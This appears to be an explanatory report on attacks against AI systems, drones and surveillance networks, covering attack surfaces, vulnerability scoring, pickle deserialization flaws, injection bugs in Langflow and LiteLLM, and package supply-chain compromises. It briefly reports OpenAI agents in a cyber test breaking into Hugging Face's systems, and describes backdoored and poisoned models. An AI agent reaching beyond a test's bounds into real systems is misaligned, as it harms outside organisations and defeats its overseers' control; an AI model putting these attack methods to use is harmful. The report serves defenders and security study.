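# Cyber-attacks on AI systems, drones and surveillance networks

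## What is an AI system made of, and what does it mean to attack one?

An AI system is a learned model together with the code, data, hardware, sensors and network links it needs to work. Attacking one means making it do something its owner did not allow, taking information from it, or stopping it from working. Most of the methods are old, because an AI system is largely ordinary software on ordinary computers, which people have broken into for decades. Learning adds further methods, because a training program derives the model's behaviour from examples. An attacker who can alter those examples, or choose the finished model's inputs, can influence what the model does, sometimes without breaking into anything.

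This report covers drones and surveillance cameras because many of them now run learned models, and because they work in places their owners do not control, such as on street poles, over other people's land, or at the other end of a radio link. A wrong output can steer a drone off course or send a police officer to the wrong address.

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, identify five layers of an AI system that an attacker can reach: the learned model, the data, the software frameworks, the run-time environment and the hardware. They stress that the model is one component of a larger system that includes sensors, storage and other parts.

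### One drone, from the first photograph to the operator's screen

Suppose a company builds a camera drone that finds vehicles in its video and draws a box around each one for an operator on the ground. The drone's parts are typical of real systems.

The company starts by gathering aerial photographs, some from its own flights and some from public collections, and pays people to mark the vehicles in them. Smith and Ingram point out that collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, which therefore rely on public or commercial datasets. As a result, outsiders have usually handled part of the data before the company receives it. A preprocessing program then resizes the pictures and rescales their brightness values. The drone has to repeat those steps on live video, so tampering with the rescaling can distort results in the laboratory or in the air.

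During training, a program feeds the pictures to the model, compares each output with the human label, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model outputs, and the program saves them in a file when training ends. Someone who opens that file sees a very long list of numbers and can tell little from it about how the model will classify a given truck. A malicious change to the weights is therefore much harder to spot than a malicious line of code.

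The file is often too big for a small aircraft, so engineers compress it. One method, quantisation, stores each number with less precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as a separate attack surface because academic researchers have built models in which compression triggers the bad behaviour, so a company that tests only the full-size model would miss it.

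On the drone, a program loads the compressed file, takes frames from the camera and runs the model on them. That program depends on an operating system, which depends on a chip. Separate firmware, the software built into the flight controller, keeps the aircraft in the air. The drone sends video and boxes by radio to the ground control station, the computer from which the operator plans and directs the flight.

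| Stage | What an attacker could steal | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Pictures that reveal where the company flies and what it looks for | Labels, so that one type of truck counts as background | Access to the data, which delays the next model |
| Training computers | Training code and unfinished weights | The training program or a library it uses | The training run |
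| Saved model file | The weights, and with them the cost of making them | The weights, or the whole file by substitution | Recognition, by deleting or corrupting the file |
| Program that runs the model | Frames and results in memory | The results, for example by dropping boxes | The program, by crashing or slowing it |
| Operating system and chip | Passwords, keys and stored video | Any program on the device | The whole onboard computer |
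| Radio link | Video and position | Commands or position signals | Contact, by jamming (drowning the signal in noise) |
| Operator's screen | Flight plans and recordings | The picture or the boxes on display | The operator's view |

The rows depend on one another. An attacker who controls the drone's operating system can change the boxes without altering the model file the company shipped, so testing the model alone would not reveal the attack.

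### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The last three columns of the table correspond to what security engineers call confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Intercepting a drone's video breaches it, and so does logging in to a shop's camera without permission to watch the till. Integrity means that only authorised people can change the information or how the system behaves. Changing a drone's stored route violates it, and so does replacing a camera's live picture with footage from a quiet night. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Jamming a drone's control link attacks availability, and so does crashing a camera recorder just before a burglary.

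People tend to notice availability attacks, because a blank screen prompts them to investigate. Copying video leaves the original in place, and a camera that shows a plausible false picture may give its owner no reason to check.

The definitions need some broadening to fit learned models. The standard taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Under that definition, a pattern painted on a truck's roof can violate a drone's integrity even though nobody has altered any stored data. The taxonomy mostly uses "privacy" where older ones use "confidentiality", and the term covers the secrecy of the model's weights as well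 as of information about the people in the training data. Its availability category includes inputs that force a model into unusually heavy computation, which would presumably also shorten a battery-powered aircraft's flight time.

Some attacks fall under two headings. Smith and Ingram describe an attacker who floods a system with false alarms. Each alarm is a wrong output, and a few thousand of them make the system useless.

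### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Ideally, a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maker, often with a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the problem. The flaw then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously, and the maker issues a corrected version, called a patch. Attackers may then use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch.

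Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign CVE numbers to flaws and publish the records, ideally when a flaw first becomes public. Many software makers number flaws in their own products. If a maker cannot assign numbers and refuses to request one, or does not reply, the person who found the flaw can apply to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme. This route matters for cheap cameras and drones whose makers have no security staff. A CVE number identifies a flaw but does not indicate how dangerous it is.

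Real cases often depart from the orderly sequence. In autumn 2026 the security company Volexity discovered intruders inside networks that used Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway through which staff log in from outside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the intruders had chained three zero-days, which are flaws exploited before the vendor has a fix. The flaws were reported and patched only after the intruders had used them. Even after installing the patches, customers had to search for intruders already inside, because the intruders' activity evaded Ivanti's own checking tool.

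Other flaws are never patched. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting Idunno.AntiCsrf, an old add-on for websites. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) describes a fix as unlikely because nobody has updated the project for many years. The advice was to replace it. Owners of a camera whose maker has gone out of business face the same choice, but replacing a camera also means someone has to take it down and install another.

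### Severity scores and the list of exploited flaws

Two public measures help defenders decide what to fix first, and they answer different questions.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The main part of the score, the base score, combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much harm follows. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists some of the factors in version 4: whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something, and whether the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, low or nil, both in the flawed system and in systems beyond it. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take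 full control of a camera would score near the top, but it would score lower if the attacker first needed the administrator's password.

The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking or where the camera is installed. Version 4 has separate threat and environmental metrics for those, but if nobody fills them in, the calculation uses default values and still produces a number that looks complete. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity rather than risk and warns against using it alone.

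The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, and a clear remedy, which may be taking the product off the network. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research, laboratory demonstrations and published proofs of concept do not count.

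The two measures may not match. On one day in October 2026, CISA added both a medium-severity and a critical flaw in the AhsayCBS software to its catalogue (Help Net Security, *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products*, 2026). Ten flaws it added on 25 November had scores from 5.3 to 10 (Infobae, *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan*, 2026). Each score describes one flaw, whereas intruders combine several, as they did at Ivanti's customers. Since June 2026, CISA has required federal agencies to weigh both kinds of information. Their deadlines for fixing a flaw depend on whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives (CISA, 2026).

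The catalogue is small compared with the number of known vulnerabilities. The unofficial tracker 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* listed 1,805 entries in late November 2026, while CISA already knew of about a quarter of a million vulnerabilities when the catalogue passed 1,000 entries, according to CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. The catalogue is also growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small news site's own count, has 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, against 224 in the same months of 2025. The rise could come from more attacks or more diligent recording, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

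The catalogue also covers AI systems only partly. It can record a flaw in AI software, as it did in November 2026 with MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. But it is not well suited to recording a model that mistakes a painted truck for a shed, because there is no faulty line of code to assign a number to and no patch to mandate. An AI product's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

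### Who attacks, and how anyone knows

Criminals mostly want money, and they can make it from a hijacked computer whether or not it runs a model. States spy and prepare sabotage. Activists want publicity or disruption. Insiders already have the passwords. Researchers attack systems to find weaknesses before the others do, usually on their own equipment or with the owner's permission.

Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from researchers. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Far fewer incidents have been disclosed, and even those reports can lack detail. Volexity caught the Ivanti intruders at work but could not determine their ultimate objective. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, and victims often prefer not to disclose attacks. The public record is therefore good evidence of which attacks are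 possible, but not of how often they happen.

### Three ways in

An attacker can use an accidental flaw in the system's code. For example, a drone's video-reading program might mishandle a malformed file and let the sender run commands on the aircraft. Such attacks aren't specific to AI, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The owner can fix the flaw by installing a patch, if one exists.

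An attacker can also plant something before the system goes into use, such as false labels in a public dataset, malware in a model file, or a hidden change in a library that the company will download. The customer then installs the attack with the product or receives it in a routine update. Repairing the system means finding the bad component and rebuilding from clean ones, which may include retraining.

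The remaining way is to feed the system deceptive input while it works. The code and the trained model are intact, but the picture, sound or text contains something that makes the model go wrong. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are in use because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

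These categories overlap, and some attacks fit none of them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so an attacker has to plant it during training and later supply an input containing the trigger. Jamming fits none of the three categories because it attacks the radio link, not the AI. An attacker who gets in through an ordinary software flaw doesn't need to fool the model, because swapping its weights or editing its results is simpler. Smith and Ingram argue that such attacks are often more practical than the mathematically crafted inputs that fill the academic literature, provided the attacker has access to the computer. A ground station on an office network may well give that access, but someone standing in a field under a drone can probably interfere only with the radio signal and what the camera sees.

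## Why does AI software have the same flaws as other software?

A trained model's weights are numbers stored in a file. They do nothing until a program reads them, combines them with an input and passes on the result. People write that program in the same languages and under the same deadlines as other software, and they make the same mistakes in it.

A chatbot that answers customers' questions from a company's documents relies on several programs. A web server receives the question, and a gateway checks the customer's account. Another program searches the documents and adds what it finds to the question. An inference server, which keeps the model loaded on graphics processors, runs the model on the combined text. More code turns the model's numerical output into words, logs the exchange and perhaps updates a database. Only one of these steps uses the model. An attacker who controls any of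 the programs can probably read the conversation or change the answer.

### How much code there is

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure how much software a large AI system involves. They listed the jobs in building and running one, from collecting data to monitoring the finished service, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job. They kept the 48 projects for which a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented use in a working product. They then traced the packages, or ready-made pieces of software, that these projects need, either directly or through other packages.

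The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Those dependencies have their own dependencies, and together they bring in 11,508 packages with another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in a project that an operator chose, nearly four more come from packages that the operator probably never looked at. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages programs, runs them across many machines and collects their logs. Most of this infrastructure is not specific to AI and could also be used in a bank's data centre.

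These figures describe one plausible stack. A different choice of projects would give a different total, and a language model asked for candidates tends to name famous ones. A firm that only runs a finished model needs much less software, and a drone needs even less. But the count is also incomplete, because Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for projects in C and C++, and their map omits links that form while programs run, such as calls to a graphics driver. I would treat 392 million as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

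Even very reliable packages add up to a risk at this scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. Each package then has a 0.9999 chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all 11,508 do is 0.9999 to the power of 11,508, or about 32%, so the chance of at least one serious flaw is about 68%. This result depends heavily on the invented 1 in 10,000 figure. At 1 in 100,000 the chance falls to about 11%, and at 1 in 1,000 a flaw is nearly certain.

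Flaws in real packages are not independent, because programmers copy code from one another, the same people maintain several packages, and a researcher who discovers a new kind of mistake looks for it everywhere. Suppose flaws came in groups of ten, so that if one package in a group was faulty, the other nine were too. The average number of flawed packages would stay the same, at a little over one a year. The chance of any flaw in a given year would drop from 68% to about 11%, but when a flaw did appear, ten packages would need urgent repair at once. The calculation also does not account for whether an attacker could use the flaw. A fault in code that the AI system never runs may do no harm.

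### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the problems developers raise in more than two million posts on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and GitHub, where programmers keep code and discuss faults in it. Only about 1% of the posts contained an explicit security word such as "vulnerability", so the researchers trained a small language model on hand-labelled examples to find others. This brought the total to 312,868 security posts, about 14% of the collection. The total is rough, because about 13% of the flagged posts in a sample they checked by hand were false alarms.

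They then analysed 753 genuine posts in detail and sorted the problems into 32 kinds. Their counts add up to 1,525 instances. Of these, 1,284 (84%) involved ordinary software and the outside packages and services around it, 164 involved the model's inputs and outputs, and 77 involved the data.

The 84% needs some discounting because it includes accidents as well as attacks. The largest group, with 325 instances, is incompatible files and packages that make programs crash or behave unpredictably, which many people would simply call bugs. Without that group, ordinary flaws still make up 80%. A more serious worry is that developers report the problems they can see. They can easily spot a crash, but they may never notice and post about a model that has learned something false.

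Only 320 of the 312,868 posts mention a CVE number. Many of the others would never qualify for one, but the gap suggests that official lists miss much of what goes wrong in AI projects.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, analysed data that included 854 machine-learning repositories from GitHub and a database of Python security notices. The most common flaws, none of which involves machine learning, allowed denial of service (making a program unavailable), failed to check input properly, or let a program write beyond the memory reserved for it. The most severe flaws came from packages that included the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim. The researchers used a language model to extract threats from the literature, so their catalogue of attacks deserves more caution than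 their list of software flaws.

### Opening a message can run a program

In the sample that Nguyen and colleagues read, 85 instances concerned unsafe deserialization. Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into a form that the program can save or send, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that form.

Much AI software is written in Python, which comes with a format called pickle for storing objects. Pickle is convenient because it can store almost any object. It does this by including instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python follows when it opens the pickle. One possible instruction is to call a function. Normally that function creates the object, but whoever writes the pickle chooses the function, and Python has functions that delete files or start other programs. The function runs before the receiving program has an object to inspect.

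Python works as designed here, and its documentation warns people not to open pickles from sources they don't trust. Formats such as JSON avoid the problem because they hold only text, numbers and simple structures, not instructions, but they take more work because the programmer has to convert each object explicitly. Some model files are dangerous to open because pickles can contain instructions, as the next section explains.

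### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six projects

In 2024 researchers at the security company Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Large models often run on several processors or machines that have to exchange messages. Llama Stack did this with ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library whose Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and immediately opens it as a pickle. This might be tolerable between trusted machines on a closed network, but Llama Stack used the function on connections that required no login. Anyone who could reach such a connection could send a pickle containing code, and the server would run it.

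Meta fixed the flaw quickly. Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in several other inference servers, because programmers had copied it between projects. One file in SGLang, a popular inference server, opens with a note that its programmers adapted it from vLLM, another inference server, and they copied the faulty message handling too. Modular, an AI software company, had borrowed from both for its Max Server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its account in November 2025. The status of the projects at that time was as follows:

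| Project | CVE number | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Patched in October 2024; JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Fixed in May 2025; a new engine without the flaw became the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in May 2025; the server checks that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Patched in June 2025; another data format replaced pickle |
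| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes, although the maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Still vulnerable; Microsoft's project is a research framework |

The fixes vary in strength. Replacing pickle removes the dangerous step. Nvidia's check blocks outsiders only as long as the key stays secret. The new default engine in vLLM protects people who install the new version and keep the default.

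Copied code also doesn't receive fixes through package updates. SGLang's maintainers could have picked up the fix by updating vLLM if they had used it as a package, but a copied file stays the same until somebody notices the flaw. Package managers don't record copying, so it would not appear in a map like Cesarano and Monperrus's. A CVE entry doesn't help much either, because it names the product in which somebody reported the flaw. The owner of an SGLang server who searched for SGLang would not have found the vLLM entry.

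It is harder to say how much damage ShadowMQ could have done. Oligo demonstrated the attack on Nvidia's and Modular's software and reports no criminal use of it. Its researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly part of working inference servers. But many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and Oligo does not say how many servers an attacker could have taken over. Oligo also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that detects this kind of attack. The copied code is well documented, though, and the maintainers' patches confirm that the flaw was real.

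### Missing authentication

Authentication means checking who is making a request before acting on it. Developers often leave it out of tools they expect people to run on their own laptops, but users then connect some of these tools to the internet. In one GitHub discussion that Nguyen and colleagues quote, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had unknowingly opened more than 1,000 installations to the public by choosing a start-up option they didn't understand.

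Langflow shows how an authentication gap can survive a repair. It is an open-source tool for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. Each diagram is called a "flow", and its boxes can contain Python code. Langflow's developers wanted visitors to be able to run flows that an owner had made public, so they didn't require a login for that function. But the function also accepted flow definitions from visitors, so a stranger could send in a flow containing his own code and the server would run it.

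MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* distinguishes the flaw from a similar one in 2025, which the developers had fixed by requiring a login for a different function that ran code from outside. The newer flaw remained open until version 1.9.0. The developers could not simply require a login again, because this function was meant for people without accounts, but it should not have accepted code from them.

### Memory errors in media decoders

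A decoder turns a compressed picture or video into pixels that a model can read. Programmers write many decoders in C or C++ for speed, and in these languages they have to reserve memory themselves. If a decoder reserves space based on the size and structure recorded in a picture file, then writes more data than the space can hold, the excess overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes take it over.

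This happened with libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to decode WebP images. In September 2023 Google patched a flaw of this kind in it, CVE-2023-4863, and warned that an exploit was already in circulation. The flaw reached AI software because Pillow, the usual Python package for handling images, came with its own copy of libwebp, so Pillow's maintainers also had to issue a new release. Foundjem and colleagues link Pillow and the image program ImageMagick, among other packages, to the most severe flaws in machine-learning projects.

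The danger depends on where the pictures come from. A drone that decodes only the video from its own camera gives an attacker little opportunity, because the camera produces well-formed data whatever it is pointed at. A server that accepts photographs from the public is much more exposed, and so is a camera recorder that will decode a stream from any device on its network.

### Injected commands

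Programs often build a command or a database query as a line of text that includes something a user typed. If the user's text contains a character that the database treats as punctuation, such as a closing quotation mark, the database reads whatever follows as part of the query. The remedy, known for decades, is to send the query and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as code.

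LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. It holds the keys for all of them (a key is a password that lets a program use and pay for another company's service). According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the code that checked a caller's key put whatever the caller sent directly into the text of a database query. Someone without a valid key could therefore send specially written text in its place to read the gateway's database, and might have been able to change it. Version 1.83.7 fixed this by passing the caller's text separately from the query.

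The same release fixed another flaw in LiteLLM. Two functions for testing connections to outside tools let a user supply a command, which the machine then ran. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA confirmed attacks on this flaw in June 2026 by adding it to its catalogue. On its own, the flaw could be used only by an attacker with an account. Particle's *CISA Adds LiteLLM Command‑Injection Flaw to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities List* describes how researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai removed the need to log in by combining the flaw with a weakness in Starlette, a general-purpose Python library for handling web requests.

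### From disclosure to attack

Attackers use these flaws. CISA's catalogue gained at least seven entries for Langflow, LiteLLM and Starlette between March and September 2026. Three are for Langflow. The first, added in March, is the flaw described above. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports another in July, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports a third in August. Three more are for LiteLLM, added in May, June and September. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the September flaw, which could let a caller with a made-up access token start an authenticated session and perhaps reach the tools connected to the gateway. CISA added a Starlette flaw on the same day.

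*Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* (Callahan, 2026) counts LiteLLM, Starlette and JFrog Artifactory, a store for software packages, as the three AI targets. Only LiteLLM exists specifically for AI. Starlette and Artifactory serve all kinds of programs, though AI companies also depend on them. So the fraction reflects the difficulty of defining "AI software" as much as attackers' choice of targets.

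For two of the flaws, the security company Sysdig recorded when the attacks began. The times are in UTC.

| Flaw | Public notice | First attack Sysdig saw | Added to CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 25 March |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 20 April, 21:14 (maintainers); 24 April, 16:17 (GitHub's global database) | 26 April, 04:24 | 8 May |

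Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attacks on Langflow began about 20 hours after the notice of the flaw was published. Sysdig's researchers had set up decoy servers running the vulnerable version within hours of the notice. Nobody had published a working exploit on GitHub, but the notice described the flaw in enough detail for attackers to build one. The first requests came from four internet addresses and were identical, so they were probably one person's automated scan. Within a few more hours, attackers were searching the decoys for passwords and keys. Sysdig saw attacks from only six addresses in 48 hours, which is a small sample, and its record contains no victims because the machines were its own. Other Langflow servers may have been attacked sooner.

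The 36-hour gap that Clark (2026) reports for LiteLLM in *CVE-2026-42208* is measured from the entry in GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic warning tools. LiteLLM's maintainers had published a notice on their own page four days earlier, and measured from then, the gap was more than five days. Which figure matters depends on where a defender looks for news. The attacker went straight to the three database tables that hold keys and other secrets, but Clark, who works for Sysdig, saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used any of these secrets.

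Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when the attacks began. CISA added the Langflow flaw a week after the first attack, according to the copy of the catalogue kept by the vulnerability database GCVE, and the LiteLLM flaw twelve days after. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are already using, so an owner who waits for an entry before patching will patch after attacks have begun, whatever deadline CISA sets for federal agencies.

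Sysdig presents its Langflow result as part of a broader trend. Citing a project called Zero Day Clock, it says that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, while organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches. The true fall in exploitation time may still be steep, but it is probably less steep than those figures suggest. If the project sorts flaws by year of disclosure, then flaws from 2024 that attackers first use in 2027 are not yet in the data, and the recent median will look too short.

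eSecurity Planet reports that Microsoft documented break-ins in August 2026 involving LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, in which intruders stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. AI servers attract thieves because they tend to hold valuable keys and expensive processors. Sysdig adds that data-science teams install many of these servers and may patch them more slowly than the people who run a company's main systems would. That is plausible, but Sysdig provides no data on it.

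### AI models as attackers

AI models can now do some of the work of finding software flaws. An agent is a model connected to programs that let it take actions, such as running commands, and see the results. It can read a project's source code, try an input the programmer may not have foreseen, and use the resulting error message to choose the next input. Human testers work in much the same way, but one operator can run many agents at once.

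Victims often can't tell whether an AI agent was involved in an attack. The person who attacked the LiteLLM decoys knew how the software names its database tables. Clark thinks the attacker either had read LiteLLM's public code beforehand or had help from a language model, and the record is consistent with both explanations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in controlled tests that the newest models did better on its cyber tasks than expected from the earlier trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026).

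A cyber test can also reach real victims. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing one broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Defenders can use the same tools, and a maintainer who has an agent search for copies of a known mistake might catch the next flaw like ShadowMQ early. But timing favours attackers, because they can use a flaw on the day an agent finds it, while defenders have to write a patch, publish it and wait for thousands of users to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where to look.

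### Will AI software grow out of it?

AI software may have these flaws merely because it is young. Web programmers also made many injection mistakes until standard tools began to separate queries from user input by default. Meta and Modular have already replaced pickle in the code Oligo criticised. A rise in reported flaws may also mean that more people are looking for them, which helps software improve.

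I think this is true of particular mistakes but not of security overall. Large projects will probably stop opening pickles from strangers over unprotected connections, since that habit is easy to give up. But Langflow's record since 2025 does not look like steady progress. Its developers fixed one way of running outside code in 2025 and another in version 1.9.0, and ThaiCERT describes the August 2026 flaw as affecting everything up to version 1.10.0. Similarly, LiteLLM users who updated to 1.83.7 in the spring were safe from two flaws but then needed 1.84.0 for the next one.

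Age does little to protect software. Libwebp had been in use for more than a decade when attackers exploited it. On the day CISA added the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws to its catalogue, it also added two in SonicWall's remote-access equipment, one with the maximum severity score of 10. Mature products from companies with security departments keep appearing in the catalogue.

AI software may also take longer to mature than most software, because developers keep replacing it. Each new inference server starts with code borrowed from earlier ones. Oligo's researchers say code-writing assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones. They offer no figures, but if they are right, an old mistake can appear in a new project whose authors have never seen the file it came from.

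## How can an AI system be sabotaged before it is used?

The flaws described in the previous section were accidents. In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately alters a package, model file or dataset that the victim will later install or train on.

The drone company from the first section would face these risks roughly in order as it builds its vehicle detector. It installs packages, downloads a model that someone else has trained, and then trains that model further on its own pictures and public ones.

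### The false PyTorch dependency of 2022

Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anyone can upload code. The usual installer, pip, looks up a package and its dependencies by name.

PyTorch is a library that many developers use to build and train models. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept in its own store. The team had not registered the name on PyPI, the public store for Python packages. In December 2022 a stranger registered it there and uploaded a copy with extra code. When the installer, pip, found the name in both stores, it installed the stranger's version because PyPI took priority. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

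According to PyTorch, the false package reached people who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version. The extra code ran only if a program loaded the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. The code collected the user's name, settings that can include passwords, the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers constantly make to find internet addresses.

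The team learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. It switched to a differently named dependency and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which outsiders can't verify.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM, the gateway described in the previous section, probably began with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. Attackers compromised Trivy in March 2026. According to Trend Micro, the altered version searched build machines for passwords and keys, sent them to a lookalike web address, and then ran the usual scan, so its output looked normal.

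LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states as fact that this exposed an API token, a password that lets a program publish packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe it did, and the notice on Openwall (2026), a security site, says it apparently did.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two new versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so anyone reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. Both versions collected cloud passwords, database passwords, login keys and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python ran every time it started, even to run a program unrelated to LiteLLM.

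A bug in that file exposed the attack. A developer at the company FutureSearch was using a code editor with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload. The file started a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and started a third, and so on until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. The developer restarted it and investigated the freeze with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. FutureSearch published the transcript, which ends with a public warning. Without this bug, the malware might have stayed available much longer.

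LiteLLM's maintainers say the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because it runs the store and has the logs. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 230,000 to 300,000 over the same length of time. So between 40% and 50% of installs were set to accept the newest version. The number of victims is harder to estimate, because one automated build system can download a package many times a day. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle for running the gateway, was unaffected because its package list named exact versions.

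If a stolen key belongs to someone who maintains another package, the attackers can publish malware in that package too. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, a malicious release of telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service, was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces it to the same Trivy compromise.

### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a package that handles the routine parts of training a model. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* analyses two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, that appeared on PyPI on 30 April. Whenever a program loaded the package, their code started in the background, downloaded a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a scrambled 11-megabyte script. The script looked for cloud passwords and for tokens to GitHub and npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI.

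Costa, writing for the security company Safety, used traces in the files to work out how the package was replaced. Lightning's normal build process publishes three related packages within five seconds of each other. This time only one appeared, built with a different version of Python. She concluded that someone with valid publishing credentials had bypassed the build process. Snyk, another security company, thinks that person probably held a long-lived publishing token. Lightning AI, the company behind the package, was still investigating the cause on 12 May, according to its advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026).

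Costa and Snyk agree that version 2.6.3 did not exist on GitHub, but they differ on whether 2.6.2 was a real release. Costa found no trace of it on GitHub. Snyk says it was a release that had been missing from PyPI for six weeks, and that a user complained about its absence on 20 April. If Snyk is right, some developers were waiting for the version that the attacker supplied.

About an hour after the first upload, the attacker released version 2.6.3 with the debugging messages removed, which suggests that a person rather than a self-spreading program was responsible. Someone flagged the versions on PyPI, and within minutes a community member posted a warning on GitHub. When a security researcher posted another warning, an account belonging to the project closed it after about a minute with a meme telling developers to be silent. The attacker had probably taken over that account too. PyPI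 quarantined the versions within hours. Costa puts normal downloads at more than 11 million a month, or about 15,000 an hour, but this covers every version, so it is only a rough guide to exposure.

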